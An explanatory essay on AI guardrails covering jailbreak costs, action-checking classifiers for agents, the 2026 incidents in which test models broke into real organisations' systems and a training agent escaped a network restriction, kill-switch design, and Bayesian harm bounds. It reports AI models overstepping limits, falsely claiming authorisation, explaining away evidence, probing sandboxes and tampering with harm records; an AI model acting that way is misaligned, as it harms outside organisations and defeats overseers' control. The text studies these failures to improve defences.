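The first comparison shows a 40-fold increase, but it involves only two models. The testers already knew the ten-minute attack from public sources, but they had to invent a new one for the later model. Much of the increase may therefore come from blocking known attacks. Blocking them is still useful protection, since the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

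Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in separate classifiers and extra training rather than to smarter models. Companies have spent most on biology, which also explains the differences between subjects. Davies calls attack time a rough measure and expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work will become a poorer guide to safety if attackers can automate the search.

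Results from 2026 don't show another jump. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in the spring, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. The six hours can't be compared directly with the earlier seven because the subjects differ. They may even be an improvement, if requests outside biology took ten minutes before.

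FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using an automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built the toolkit, which combines the elements of known jailbreaks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models.

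An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject cost $58, and one that worked only for cybersecurity cost $24. Attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 figure applies only to an attacker who relies on this toolkit. Penligent, a security vendor, reports in its blog post *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* that the UK institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those specific attacks before release, which may partly explain why FAR.AI found none. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and reports that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

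The differences between developers may matter more than the strength of the best filter, because attackers can switch models. If several models share a capability, an attacker can use the one with the weakest protection. FAR.AI considers the gap between developers fixable, because every weakness it found has a known defence that another developer already uses.

### What cost and delay can achieve

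The theorems rule out a perfect filter, but a filter that attackers can eventually break may still prevent many attacks, because some people will give up and others will reveal themselves while trying.

Suppose that each attempt at a jailbreak has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of getting the account banned (invented figures). If the user keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of succeeding first is

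0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%.

Without bans, a user who kept trying would eventually succeed. With ten accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 61%. Checks on who can open an account therefore add protection without making the filter more accurate. Open-weight models lack this protection because nobody can ban a user who runs the model at home.

Safeguards can also reduce harm by delaying misuse. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that they won't prevent all misuse, partly because the cost of building a model with any given capability falls quickly. But strong defences on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders have a new capability that most attackers lack. During that period, a company could use the same AI to find and fix flaws in its software.

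The buffer helps only if people use it to prepare. For cybersecurity, the narrowing gap between open and closed models suggests that the buffer is getting shorter. Repairing software can take days, but preparing for a new biological threat can take years, so a six-month delay may help much less against a pandemic than against a cyberattack.

### Other layers of defence

Filters are one layer among several. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes five current practices at three levels:

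- **In the model:** filtering the training data, and further training after the main training run
- **In deployment:** monitoring, and controlling who has access
- **In governance:** evaluating a model before release, to decide whether and how to release it and what safeguards it needs

As with pairs of classifiers, extra layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. For example, disguising a request may get it past a classifier, but it doesn't give the model knowledge that its developer kept out of the training data. The five practices offer little protection against another developer's open-weight model unless that developer follows them too.

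Some defences don't depend on AI developers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an early statement of this approach, argued in 2024 that society should build resilience as well as restrict what AI systems can do. Developers have since accepted part of the argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, stresses in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that measures across society are important to complement technical safeguards against biological misuse. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the International AI Safety Report also gives resilience a critical role. The Report's recommendations include stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats.

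In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today". They want a broad set of defences with resilience at the centre, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. The progress of open-weight models in cybersecurity supports that expectation. Their claim about neglect has less support. The essay announces a research organisation they are founding, and it doesn't compare what society spends on each kind of defence.

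Resilience works however the attacker got help. A hospital that can restore its records from a protected backup can recover from an attack whether the attacker jailbroke a closed model, downloaded an open one or used no AI. But some harms, such as deaths in a pandemic, cannot be undone, and for those it is still worth making the first dangerous answer as hard to get as possible.

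## Can a guardrail stop harm that the AI itself sets in motion?

Jailbreaks, split tasks and stolen models all involve a person who wants something harmful, but an agent can also cause harm that nobody wants, for example by deleting a company's only backups to reduce the storage bill. A guardrail then has to catch the mistake by checking the agent's actions.

### What an action check has to know

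An action check works from the user's instruction, the state of the computer and the proposed action. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, a set of tests for such checks, write each case as

x = (u, sₜ₋₁, aₜ),

where u is the instruction, sₜ₋₁ is the state just before step t, and aₜ is the action proposed for that step. The guardrail gives each action one of three labels:

- allowed, for a suitable next step in the user's task
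- unrelated, for a step that doesn't help with the task but does no harm
- unsafe, for a step that would cause or enable a serious side effect that the task doesn't require

It lets allowed actions run and blocks the others.

The danger of deleting the backups depends on s rather than on u or a. s includes whether a second copy exists, whether last night's backup finished properly and whether the law requires the company to keep old records. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous on any computer, but the same delete command can be routine on one computer and do severe damage on another.

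As an invented example, suppose agents at 100 companies propose the same deletion of backups, and at five of the companies the backups are the only copy of the data. A check that can't look for other copies has to give all 100 deletions the same 5% risk, however intelligent it is. If it blocks them all, 95 of the blocks are wrong, and if it allows them all, five companies lose their data. A check that can look for other copies needs to block only five.

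The instruction doesn't settle whether deleting files is acceptable, because people rarely state limits they would expect a colleague to know. Deleting files is an obvious way to save storage, so a check that tested only whether the action served the user's goal would approve it.

An agent can cause harm indirectly, through another program that acts later. For example, it might cut the time a company keeps its backups from 90 days to one. That night, the company's ordinary clean-up program would delete every backup more than a day old. To block the change, a guardrail has to predict what the clean-up program will do with the new setting.

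### How well do models judge actions?

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took 40 ordinary computer tasks that an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete, and made 45 harder ones from them. They kept the user's instruction the same but changed the computer so that an easy way of doing the task would cause damage, while a safe way remained available. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, but the history also contains other sites with "youtube" in their addresses. In another, the user wants to export a spreadsheet, but the suggested filename already belongs to a different file. After each run, a program checked the files and settings for damage.

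Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely. In the other 17 it did what the user had asked but caused damage in the process. It did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something, as in the backups example.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also tested guardrails on 324 single actions. People had labelled 80 of these as allowed, 116 as unrelated and 128 as unsafe, using the same information that the guardrails received. The approximate error rates below are calculated from the scores the researchers published for each label.

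| Guardrail | Unsafe actions not labelled unsafe | Unsafe or unrelated actions let through | Suitable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 31% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 27% | 23% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 16% | 30% |
| DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 22% | 8% |

The first column overstates the danger because a guardrail still blocks an unsafe action that it mistakes for one unrelated to the task. DeAction, a guardrail from earlier research, recognised only about a fifth of the unsafe actions as unsafe, but it blocked many of the rest as unrelated to the task. Its accuracy was 84% on the tests published with it and 58% here, so a good score on one set of actions may be a poor guide to performance on another.

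Gemini made the fewest errors overall, but it was much more accurate on easy cases than on hard ones. It correctly labelled all 49 actions from ordinary tasks, all of which were harmless. On 58 actions from the altered tasks, its accuracy was 50%, and the best model, GPT 5.1, scored only 57%. A guardrail that approved everything would have scored 53% on those actions, because 31 of them were suitable.

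Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then ran the 45 tasks again with Gemini checking each step. When Gemini blocked an action, the agent received an explanation and could try twice more before the run ended. Damaging runs fell from 17 to 15. The guardrail turned one of the two into a safe success and stopped the other, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. A change of two runs in 45 could easily be due to chance.

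Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, which may do better. Still, the agent and the guardrail worked from the same screen, so both could easily miss the same detail. In the backups example, both might see a folder called "old" and assume that newer copies exist.

### Errors in a deployed coding agent

Auto mode, the action check in Claude Code, has more than 20 default rules for what to block. According to gu-log (2026), they cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting other people. By default, the check treats only the user's current code project as inside the trusted boundary. A first stage screens the actions, and a second stage takes another look at what the first would block. Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show what the second stage changed:

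| Test set | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Wrong blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions by overeager agents | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a task with 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block 17 on average, and few people would keep using it. With both stages the average falls to 0.8, although there is still about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors are independent. Using both stages also leads to more misses. The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

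*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from April 2026, reported much worse figures on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on four kinds of routine work: clearing out old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up stored files. A Claude Opus model, with some human verification, judged which of the agent's 253 actions were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (20%).

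Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed unsafe actions never reached it, largely because Claude Code let the agent edit project files without a check. Sending those edits to the classifier would help, but it also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did examine.

The gap between 17% and 81% comes partly from the choice of cases. The independent test used only ambiguous instructions, which are probably a minority of what people ask. Its results also depend on the judge's opinion of what an instruction covers, and reasonable people could disagree about whether "bring down the storage bill" covers old backups. Anthropic improved the classifier after both sets of figures were produced, and the improved version blocked most of the plainly dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. An action check seems to work well when the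 danger is clear from the command itself and poorly when it depends on what the user would have wanted.

### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. In each test the model had to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model online.

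Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages, but one of the systems leaked login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

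Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts and stopped when it identified the organisations as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to stop, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it broke into someone else's machine.

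The usual cybersecurity safeguards were off during the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this was intentional, since a filter that blocks hacking would also block the exercise. The incidents were therefore not guardrail failures, but Anthropic later ran its guardrails on the records of the first three incidents to find out what the guardrails would have done.

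The cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 would have stopped all three. They triggered on the opening instructions, which described an attack exercise, and flagged more than 40% of the later steps, including many from before the model reached the internet. They would have prevented the harm by blocking the test itself, whether or not the target was real.

Auto mode's classifier, which is meant to separate wanted actions from unwanted ones, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests the last figure was low because the internal model's work looked like a normal exercise, which the classifier had instructions to permit. In a few re-runs that continued after a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, and the classifier blocked it again.

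After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user what to do, so Anthropic thinks an attack like this is unlikely to proceed without the user knowing. But a user who knows about the attack may still not stop it. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic, and nobody stepped in during these tests, which ran for 10 to 34 hours.

To block the right actions and allow the exercise, a guardrail would have had to know which systems the model had permission to attack. None of the instructions listed them. Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 show how much this mattered. The researchers restarted the model from points in the record, changed what it could read, and counted how often it acted against the real company:

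| What the researchers added | Re-runs in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that nobody had. A guardrail could have blocked the attack by checking the target against a list of permitted targets, without having to judge harm.

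Mythos 5, by contrast, kept writing that its surroundings were a simulation, despite strong evidence against this. Anthropic showed each piece of that evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the task, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. This is a good argument for a separate check, because copies that were no more capable, but weren't trying to finish the task, noticed what the agent had explained away.

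A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns in between. An instruction given at the start of an hours-long task may therefore become less effective as the task goes on, while a guardrail can check every action against the limit.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another case in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. A guardrail that flagged any outside connection would not have helped, because the connection was part of the test. To identify the unauthorised actions, the guardrail would have needed the list of permitted targets.

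Anthropic's newest monitors, which it built to detect models leaving their test environments, reliably caught the behaviour in these records. This is encouraging evidence that they would catch the same failure again, but weaker evidence that they would catch failures nobody has yet thought to look for.

### When the AI may work against the check

Anthropic found no sign that the models in the four incidents tried to hide what they were doing. An AI trying to get past its guardrail would be a harder problem, because its dangerous actions would no longer be a random sample. If a check misses 7% of dangerous actions, an agent that takes one by mistake has a 7% chance of getting it through, but an agent that can identify the actions the check misses gets through every time by choosing one of those. Error rates measured on accidents may therefore be almost useless for predicting how well the check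 would stop an AI that chooses its actions to evade it.

Bengio warned that such an AI might also behave well only during tests, but the 2026 results show that believing it is being tested can make an AI behave worse. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. Mythos 5.1 did so only after correctly stating that its surroundings were simulated. Its rate on real systems could therefore be lower, but the real incidents began with models that treated real systems as part of an exercise.

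A plan can also consist of steps that each look harmless, as when users split up a task. OpenAI argues that checking single actions is no longer enough for agents that work for hours, days or weeks, because no single action shows where the whole sequence is heading. In its example, a model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post its work on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A guardrail could review the whole sequence before each decision, but it would have to read far more each time.

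Anthropic has found that a model's stated reasoning can mislead a monitor, so letting the monitor read more of what the agent writes does not always help.

### Defences that don't need to recognise harm

The storage company could avoid many of these difficulties by not giving the agent permission to delete backups. The deletion would then fail whether the agent was mistaken, hijacked or hostile, and nobody would have to predict the consequences.

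OpenAI applies the same principle to its own models in training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of defence: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. OpenAI shifts the balance between these layers as a model moves from research to staff use to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it can't yet count on a model's training alone to prevent harm.

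The most capable models now train inside three barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. None of them depends on judging whether an action is harmful. The network boundary, for example, stops a model from looking up a fact online as well as from copying itself to a computer outside the cluster.

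If a barrier fails, OpenAI needs to stop the model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can do this for every research job that runs a model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), it works as follows:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
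2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software refuses the request, and the model produces nothing more.

Control Room's switch can take up to 35 seconds to work because earlier permissions are stored temporarily. The refusal happens where the model runs, so it works even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room works again, so neither an attacker nor an AI can keep a job going by disabling the switch.

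On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the training job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

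The time during which a runaway model can act is

time to detect + time to decide + time to halt.

Control Room reduces the last part from hours to seconds, and OpenAI removes the middle part in one important case by automatically stopping a job when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Internet access is a fact about the network and is much easier to establish than harm. Detection is now the slowest part. If it took 15 minutes again, a model would have far longer to act before the alarm than after it.

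Halting an agent is most useful against harm that builds up, such as copying out a large database or breaking into one system after another. It would do little to protect backups, which an agent can delete in a few seconds.

Isolation can fail too, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. It now uses its strongest models to attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI can close the gaps it finds, but these findings also show that a carefully built barrier can have several gaps.

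The greater limitation is that isolation removes much of what makes an agent useful. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model for real work, it gains access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. From then on, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring, and it generally requires staff who use Codex to have risky actions reviewed. Isolation doesn't depend on recognising harm, but it is therefore weakest where agents do most of their work.

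A company can keep some of that protection by making actions reversible. The agent could be allowed to move backups into a holding area, and a separate system would delete them after 30 days. The company would get most of the savings on its storage bill a month late, but the engineer would have that month to discover that there was no other copy.

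## Can a guardrail guarantee a limit on the probability of harm?

Restricted permissions and holding areas limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't show how likely its next action is to cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for a mathematical upper limit on that probability. A guardrail could calculate this limit before each action runs and block the action if the limit is too high.

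Their work belongs to a line of research known as guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. They took their cue from safety-critical engineering, where quantitative guarantees already exist. Their proposed system has three parts:

- **World model:** a description of how the world works, which can be a set of rival theories with a probability for each
- **Safety specification:** a statement of which outcomes are unacceptable
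- **Verifier:** a procedure that checks whether an action violates the specification

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail is a verifier. They reduce the safety specification to a single event H, where H = 1 means that harm occurs. H can stand for any kind of harm, so in principle the same calculation applies to a poison recipe and to the deletion of a company's backups.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

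The guardrail starts with a set of theories and changes their probabilities as evidence comes in. The prior, P(τ), is the probability of theory τ before any evidence. The likelihood, P(D | τ), is how probable the observed data D would be if τ were true. The posterior, P(τ | D), is the probability of τ once the evidence has been taken into account:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / S,

where S is the sum of P(τ) × P(D | τ) over all the theories.

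Suppose the agent trying to delete the backups works for a company with a program that copies them to a second site every night. The guardrail considers three theories about that program, and its only evidence is that somebody restored a file from the second site last month. All the figures are invented.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm if the agent deletes the backups |
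|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working: the program copies everything | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Patchy: it sometimes misses files | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Stopped: it failed months ago | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The three products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the posteriors. The restored file makes "stopped" much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

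### Heeding the most cautious plausible theory

The obvious estimate of the risk is an average, weighted by the posteriors:

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0357.

With a threshold of 5%, the guardrail would allow the deletion. But if the copying program has stopped, the real probability of harm is 60%.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to members of a committee, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. In a vote, the majority can overrule the member who is right. The most pessimistic member's estimate is always at least as high as the right member's, so it is a safe upper limit. But on a large committee, somebody will predict disaster whatever the proposal, so the guardrail should consider only the members whose theories are still plausible. Bengio had outlined this idea in February 2024 in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, reasoning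 that an action is safe if the true theory is among the plausible ones and no plausible theory predicts major harm.

The 2024 paper contains two main rules for choosing which theory to heed, which take their names from the propositions that justify them.

Proposition 3.3 multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and picks the theory with the largest product. Here the products are 0.0007 for "working", 0.005 for "patchy" and 0.03 for "stopped". "Stopped" has the largest product, so the rule uses that theory's probability of harm, 0.60.

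**Proposition 4.5** ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The operator chooses α, which is between 0 and 1. The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory. "Working" always qualifies because it ranks first. "Patchy" qualifies if 0.25 ≥ α × 0.95, and "stopped" if 0.05 ≥ α × 1. If α is 0.1, "stopped" does not qualify and the estimate is 0.02. If α is 0.04, it qualifies and the estimate is 0.60.

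| Rule | Estimated probability of harm | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0357 | Allow |
| Proposition 3.3 | 0.60 | Block |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.1 | 0.02 | Allow |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.04 | 0.60 | Block |

Averaging is the best choice for an operator who trusts the posteriors and has many such decisions to make, and the average is the probability to use in the cost rule for thresholds. But errors in the posteriors also make the average wrong. If "stopped" should have had a posterior of 0.08 instead of 0.05, the average would be above 5% and the guardrail would block. The cautious rules are less sensitive to errors of that size, as long as the dangerous theory remains among those considered.

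A later paper on Scientist AI, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a guardrail that again uses the averaged probability but compares it with the probability of harm if the system does nothing. If the company would have a 0.1% chance of losing the data anyway, the deletion raises the odds of harm about 37-fold, and a guardrail with a strict limit on the increase would block it. This comparison works only where doing nothing is the safe choice.

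### What the propositions guarantee

Proposition 3.3 uses these symbols:

- τ* is the true theory.
- Z₁:ₜ is the first t observations.
- x is the context, meaning the situation and the proposed action.
- τ̃ is the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm.

It states that after enough observations,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Z₁:ₜ) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, Z₁:ₜ).

The left side is the real probability of harm, which nobody knows, and the right side is the guardrail's estimate. The proposition requires the observations to be independent and to come from one unchanging source. The theories must all be different, and it must be possible to number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The true theory must be one of them and have a prior probability above zero.

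Under these conditions the posterior of the true theory approaches 1, so it eventually ranks first and stays there. The rest of the proof is short. Write p for a theory's posterior and h for its probability of harm. Since τ̃ has the largest product,

p(τ̃) × h(τ̃) ≥ p(τ*) × h(τ*).

Once the true theory ranks first, p(τ*) is at least as large as p(τ̃), so replacing p(τ̃) with p(τ*) does not decrease the left side. Dividing both sides by p(τ*) then gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

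The proposition doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and the number can be large when theories make similar predictions. Suppose one theory puts the chance of a failed copy at 1% a night and another at 2%, and 2% is right. From even odds, it takes about 1,200 nights, or more than three years, to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right theory. Until the true theory ranks first, the rule can badly underestimate the danger. If one theory has a posterior of 0.99 and gives a 2% probability of harm, and another has a posterior of 0.01 and predicts certain harm, multiplying each posterior by its probability of harm gives 0.0198 and 0.01. The rule therefore uses the first theory's estimate of 2% and allows the action.

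Proposition 4.5 drops the requirement for independent observations from an unchanging source. This matters for agents, because what an agent observes depends on what it has already done. The theories now have numbers, i, and τᵢ is theory number i. Hₜ and xₜ are the harm and the context at time t, and Iₜ is the shortlist at that time. The operator also chooses δ, the chance of failure they will accept. If α is smaller than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

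P(Hₜ = 1 | Z₁:ₜ, τ*, xₜ) ≤ max P(Hₜ = 1 | Z₁:ₜ, τᵢ, xₜ), taken over all i in Iₜ,

at every time t and in every context.

The proof works because evidence seldom counts heavily against the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability of the true theory's posterior ever falling below δ times its prior is at most δ. If δ is 5%, for example, the true theory has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its starting probability. To see why, suppose a share's price were 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. The price wouldn't rise on average, so nobody could expect to profit by buying the share. But if the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, buyers could expect to profit by selling when it did. As long as the true theory's posterior doesn't fall below δ times its prior, the theory stays on the shortlist, so the shortlist's highest estimate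 of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's.

The failure probability δ covers the whole run, so it doesn't grow with the number of decisions, but the total harm the guardrail permits does, because small risks add up. The 2026 paper treats a limit on this total as a separate condition, which designers have to check or assume for each system.

In the backups example, neither setting of α gives much of a guarantee. If the true theory is "stopped", with a prior of 0.25, α = 0.1 requires δ to be above 0.4, so the operator's confidence in the limit is below 60%. With α = 0.04 the confidence is just under 84%, and 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.0125. Proposition 4.3, a simpler result that needs no shortlist, gives a limit of 0.03 / (0.05 × 0.25) = 2.4 at 95% confidence, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

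### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated 10-lever "bandit", a gambling machine whose payouts the player has to learn. Each lever is an action with a list of ten digits, each 0 or 1, that the agent can see. The machine has a hidden list of the same kind. An action's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a 1, and each payout varies randomly around that average. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and the agent starts by considering them all equally likely.

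If a reward is above a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The actions with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety in a business. The episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects all ten actions.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with four kinds of guardrail. Two followed the propositions, a third used the average, and a fourth used the true theory, which the others lacked. The researchers varied the threshold for blocking an action and the value of α for Proposition 4.5.

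| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost none at strict thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average | None at strict thresholds, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | Few | Low |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost everything |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
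| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions start to reduce it |

Even with perfect knowledge, an agent is not safe if the threshold is too loose. With a threshold of 10% per action, an agent that took 25 actions right at the limit would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

The cautious rules prevented explosions mostly by stopping the agent from acting. With α near 0, Proposition 4.5 rejected nearly every action even at the looser thresholds. With middling values of α, it was sometimes better than the average and sometimes worse, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer it. The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of Proposition 3.3, because the agent's choices affected the data and some hidden lists were indistinguishable, both of which violate that proposition's assumptions.

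In another 10,000 episodes, the agent chose actions at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, so that the researchers could compare the estimates from Proposition 4.5 with the real risks. At larger values of α, the estimate was above the real risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, where underestimating the risk matters most, the estimate was usually too low.

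### Why the guarantee is costly

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the true one has a prior of 1/1,024. For 95% confidence, α has to be below

0.05 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.00005.

The guardrail must then take into account every theory with a posterior of at least about 1 in 20,000. It blocks an action if any one of these theories puts the probability of harm above the threshold, even if the evidence has almost ruled that theory out. There is no guarantee once α is above about 0.001, because δ would have to be more than 1. The values of α at which the agent earned a good reward were probably well above that.

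A theory of the real world would have a far smaller prior. Bengio suggests representing theories as computer programs and giving a program of L bits a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so that shorter theories have higher priors. A program of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, would have a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³.

This is more tractable than it looks, because evidence can eliminate theories exponentially fast. Each time the true theory assigns an observation twice the probability that a rival does, the rival's posterior probability halves relative to the true theory's. About 1,000 such observations would eliminate a rival that started with the same probability as the true theory.

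Rival theories that predict the same observations and disagree only about harm can make the guardrail overcautious. For example, the theory that deleting old backups is harmless until next January and disastrous from then on fits everything anyone can observe before January as well as the ordinary theory does. Its prior is slightly lower because it takes longer to write down, but with a tiny α it stays on the shortlist and can block every deletion from January on. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution first among their open problems, since some simple theories might predict harm from harmless actions however much data the system has. They suggest that the agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

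### Tampering with the record of harm

The guardrail learns about harm from records, and an agent may be able to change them. Suppose the company counts a deletion as harmful if someone later reports a missing file. If an agent deleted the only copy of a file and then suppressed the report, the records would show the deletion as harmless.

Bengio and colleagues analyse this with two theories. In one, H = 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, H = 1 when someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so more data cannot favour the right one, and their relative probabilities stay as the priors set them.

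If the agent does tamper with a record, the evidence favours the wrong theory. Suppose the true theory gives a 90% chance of a recorded loss after some deletion, while the other theory allows for tampering and gives 10%. The record shows no loss, which had a probability of 10% under the true theory and 90% under the other, so the odds of the true theory relative to the other fall by a factor of nine.

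A small α gives some protection, because as α approaches zero, the probability that both theories stay on the shortlist for as long as the records remain accurate approaches 1. If the true theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Blocking that attempt is crucial because each successful one makes the true theory look less plausible and the next attempt harder to stop.

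### Questions with impossible premises

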